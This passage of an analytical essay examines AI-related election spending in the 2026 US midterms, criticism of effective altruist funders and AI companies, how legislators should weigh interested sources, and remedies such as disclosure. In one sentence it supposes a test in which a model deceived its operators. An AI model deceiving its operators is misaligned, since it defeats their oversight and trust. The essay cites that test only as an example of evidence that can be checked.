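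The candidates' party explains these results at least as well as AI does. Public First's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, although both had the same kind of support. In Florida's 25th district, Public First's network had backed the Republican, Scott Singer, but the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, won with Leading the Future's backing. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mostly targeted Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of their money is hard to separate from that swing.

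The clearest contest over AI was a Democratic primary in New York, where voters could not choose by party. Alex Bores, one of the candidates, had helped write the state's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, and he lost, 35 percent to 39 percent, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear victory for Leading the Future. Bores later said that the spending had raised the profile of the issue.

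About three-quarters of the money from both sides went to primaries, which was probably sensible. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising. Their best estimate of the effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero, but they found larger effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels.

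Much of this money did not inform anyone about AI. One early advertisement against Bores attacked him over immigration enforcement because he had once worked for Palantir, which supplies software to the immigration agency. Voters could not tell from the advertisement that it had been funded because of AI regulation.

Election spending may have more effect on what politicians are willing to say. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gave money to candidates of both parties, told Curi that he feared a rich and ruthless opponent would frighten politicians into silence. If legislators watch a colleague lose after writing an AI law, each may keep quiet even if most of them agree with her. Such a warning works because each legislator knows the others have seen it too, and it costs much less than defeating every supporter of regulation. The tactic seems to have failed in 2026, because the attack on Bores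 led other donors to support him. Brockman withdrew a second planned donation of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff.

Donations didn't reliably buy politicians' agreement either. Leading the Future's network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of the state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. But opponents of regulation may need only a few friendly senators to block or weaken a bill, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes.

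Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but people can name several major factors and would often have voted the same way without one of them. The ballot measures are stronger evidence because people were voting on data centres directly, and they opposed them in 40 of 41 local measures.

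Hashim nevertheless expects the new Congress to pass a strong law on frontier AI early in 2027, perhaps with mandatory tests. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need four Republican votes, and the bill would still need President Trump's signature. The law firm WilmerHale also expects AI to top the agenda. Its *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) notes that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. None of these issues is loss of control, so a mandate to regulate AI may not extend to the law Hashim describes. Both forecasters also have interests at stake. Hashim writes for Transformer, whose publisher has received money from donors who support AI safety, and WilmerHale sells advice to companies worried about investigations.

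### The charge against effective altruist donors

Effective altruism is a movement to do the most good per dollar. It began in Oxford in 2009 with a pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities. Many of its members came to see advanced AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity, and some took jobs at the companies that build it. Critics say the movement's donors have built a network that spreads alarm about AI and shapes the law without most voters knowing the network exists.

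The news site Politico made the best-known version of this charge in October 2023. It reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding more than a dozen AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon fellowship. Critics told Politico that these people drew attention from present harms to distant catastrophes, and that the licensing rules popular in Open Philanthropy's network would protect the leading AI companies. Politico also reported that Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and that Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic.

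Two months later Politico reported that RAND, a research institute, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. This is a stronger example than the fellowships because it connects the money to an institution and the institution to a particular rule. RAND said its donors did not determine its findings. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, so this kind of influence can be fragile.

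Defenders of the fellowships reply that offices choose and supervise their own fellows, and that Congress badly needs people who understand the technology. They can also point out that companies do the same thing. Politico reported in December 2023 that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had helped a scientific society place AI specialists in Senate offices. A rule against fellows whose funders have a stake in AI policy would have removed both groups.

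In 2026 the criticism came from the Trump administration and became much cruder. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September, and that a senior Pentagon official called the movement's ideology dangerous. These attacks came as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown. Some critics told Forlini's magazine that the administration was trying to discredit worry about AI before it could lead to a law.

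The attacks don't seem to have calmed people down. Forlini cites a later poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The poll had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the attacks had any effect.

There is good evidence that the network exists and has influenced officials, but much less that it created the public's worry about AI. Its donors have mostly publicised catastrophic risks, while the voters who acted on their concerns in November were deciding about data centres near their homes. The attacks also have no bearing on the arguments about AI, because a movement of mostly young, left-leaning graduates can be right or wrong about whether developers can control their systems.

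A better objection is that the sources may not be independent. Suppose a legislator hears the same warning from a fellow in her office, a think tank, a campaign group and a journalist. She may think she has four sources, but if one foundation funds them all and they rely on the same few papers, she has something closer to one. The foundation can produce this result without telling anyone what to say, by funding people who already agree with it. Those people would all be sincere, but the legislator would still not hear from competent sceptics who had no funding.

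### The charges against companies

Legislators need briefings from AI companies because nobody else knows as much about their models. But companies can choose what to leave out. In June 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had privately argued to European officials that general-purpose systems such as its own should not automatically count as high-risk under the AI Act. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been publicly calling for regulation. OpenAI said the officials had asked for its views. Its position may have been reasonable, since a general-purpose model has many harmless uses. Still, officials who heard only from OpenAI would have learned little about the case for stricter rules.

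OpenAI faced a similar complaint in 2026 because Brockman had signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House and had also funded Leading the Future, a group that fights restrictive laws. A critic from Guardrails Alliance told Reuters that such leaders supported regulation only in words. OpenAI replied that the Brockmans had donated as private citizens. Brockman has written that people can favour AI without opposing regulation. That is true, but Leading the Future opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay" development, and a mandatory test before release could do that.

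Other critics distrust the companies for the opposite reason, that they ask for too much regulation. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains enough influence over its rules or regulator to use them for its own benefit. A licensing system, for example, might cost a large AI company a small part of its budget but keep a start-up out of the market. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". The computer scientist Andrew Ng had said in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with free, open models.

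Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks that the company had supported California's SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to use regulation to crush start-ups, because the law exempts them from those duties, but it is less complete on other competitors. Anthropic also supports limits on chip exports, which handicap its Chinese rivals, whether or not that is why it supports the limits.

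The theory of capture also doesn't easily explain why the people behind the leading companies are on opposite sides. If strict rules were simply good for large AI companies, OpenAI's president and investors would have little reason to pay for a campaign against those rules. A weak national law that overrides stricter state laws seems a more likely form of capture, and companies wouldn't need to exaggerate the danger to get one.

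AI companies' warnings about catastrophe bring them publicity, and may attract investors and talented staff. Some sceptics think the companies issue these warnings to advertise how powerful their products are. But the warnings also give legislators a reason to impose costs on the companies, and customers a reason to hesitate. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in late 2026, when a law that delayed their next models could have cost them a great deal. The motives are probably mixed, and may differ between a chief executive and the company's researchers.

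### What to infer from a speaker's interest

A warning is better evidence of danger when the speaker would have been unlikely to give it if there were no danger. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes this exact:

Odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is serious ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose a legislator initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new AI model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. The chances in the table are invented.

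| Who gives the warning | Chance if danger is serious | Chance if it is not | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group that exists to warn about AI | 95% | 80% | 23% |
| A company that gains publicity but risks new rules | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| A company that only loses by warning | 30% | 3% | 71% |

The campaign group's warning hardly changes her belief, even if the group is completely honest, because she expected to hear it either way. A company's reassurance deserves little weight for the same reason. If the campaign group announced that it had examined the model and was not worried, her belief should fall from 20 percent to about 6 percent.

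This calculation applies when the legislator knows only that somebody gave a warning. If the campaigner also shows the legislator a test in which a model deceived its operators, and an independent expert can repeat it, the campaigner's motives matter much less. Motives matter most for claims that a listener can't check, which include most forecasts about AI.

People take a speaker's interest into account. In an experiment that Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published in 1966, a convicted criminal persuaded few people when he argued that prosecutors had too much power. He was much more persuasive when he argued, against his own interest, that they should have more. People who leave well-paid jobs to warn about their work benefit from the same effect. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an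 agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take such shares away.

These sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity, but someone who has spent years among people worried about AI may give up a fortune for a sincere but mistaken belief.

People also tend to forget where a claim came from. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to trusted or distrusted sources. One article, on atomic submarines, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Students were about three times as likely to move towards an article's view when they trusted the source. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, because students who had distrusted the source had moved towards the article's view and the others had moved back.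 A legislator who discounts a lobbyist's claim in a meeting might therefore repeat it a month later, having forgotten who made it.

People can overreact to who funded a study. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim's team gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The summaries varied in the quality of the trial and in whether they named a drug company or the government as the funder. Doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had paid for the trial as when the government had, and they marked down company-funded trials as much when the design was good as when it was bad. Some suspicion was justified, because reviews of real trials have found that company-funded studies reach favourable conclusions more often. But the doctors could see how well each trial was designed, and a good design should have reassured them.

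No similar experiment seems to have tested legislators on AI. The nearest evidence is the study of veterans' bills, in which legislators seemed to respond to a neutral aide but not to a campaigner. Researchers could easily test whether the funder matters by sending every office the same AI briefing and randomly naming a company, a foundation or a public agency as its funder.

### Remedies

Voters can't allow for a funder's interests if they don't know who the funder is. Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and Campaign Legal Center recommends more of it, but American law leaves large gaps. Some non-profits can keep their donors secret. Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog group alleges that this broke the disclosure rules.

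Disclosure can also backfire. In a 2005 study, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. They exaggerated, and exaggerated more when they had to disclose how they were paid, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not enough, and their estimates were worse than those of people who knew nothing about the payments. Disclosure may work better in politics, where journalists and opponents can use it, than when an adviser is speaking to a single busy listener.

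In pooled funding, several donors pay into a fund and an independent board decides how to spend it. The US government and vehicle makers have jointly funded air pollution research this way since 1980, through the Health Effects Institute. Industry had challenged two studies that linked fine particles to early deaths. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis that confirmed the studies' main findings, and both sides found it hard to dismiss because both had paid for it. A fund for AI briefings would also need donors with different interests. It would not have them if Coefficient Giving pooled its money with foundations that already agreed with it, or if OpenAI pooled its money with Google and Meta.

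Another option is to let interested parties brief officials together and criticise one another. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition between biased experts can bring out the whole truth if the experts can withhold facts but can't lie about them. Each side then has a reason to reveal whatever the other has left out. This would work well for the text of a bill or the results of a test, but less well for the chance of losing control of AI, because neither side can prove its estimate. It also assumes that somebody can afford to speak for every important interest, and people who lose benefits because of biased software rarely have a lobbyist.

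An organiser can make these sessions more useful by asking each side to name the strongest fact against its own position. By the reasoning above, a legislator learns more from a concession than from further argument. The organiser should also avoid giving a fringe view equal time merely because it has a rich sponsor, which is how the tobacco companies kept a settled question in dispute.

Public funding makes experts independent of companies and donors, though it exposes them to pressure from ministers and parliamentary majorities. It is also cheap compared with campaign spending. Members of Congress have sought $6 million for a new technology office, about a twelfth of what AI super PACs spent on the midterms. A publicly funded expert could read the material from every side and tell a legislator which claims the sides agree on.

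Congress can also demand information that nobody would volunteer. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas to examine how federal agencies have handled AI. The firm also expects legislators to look more closely at how companies test their models before release and monitor them afterwards, and Congress could use the same powers for that. If a company's engineers wrote before a release that their tests were inadequate, a legislator would not need to ask who had paid for the warning, because employees usually write internal documents to get work done rather than to persuade Congress. Such documents can still mislead, however.
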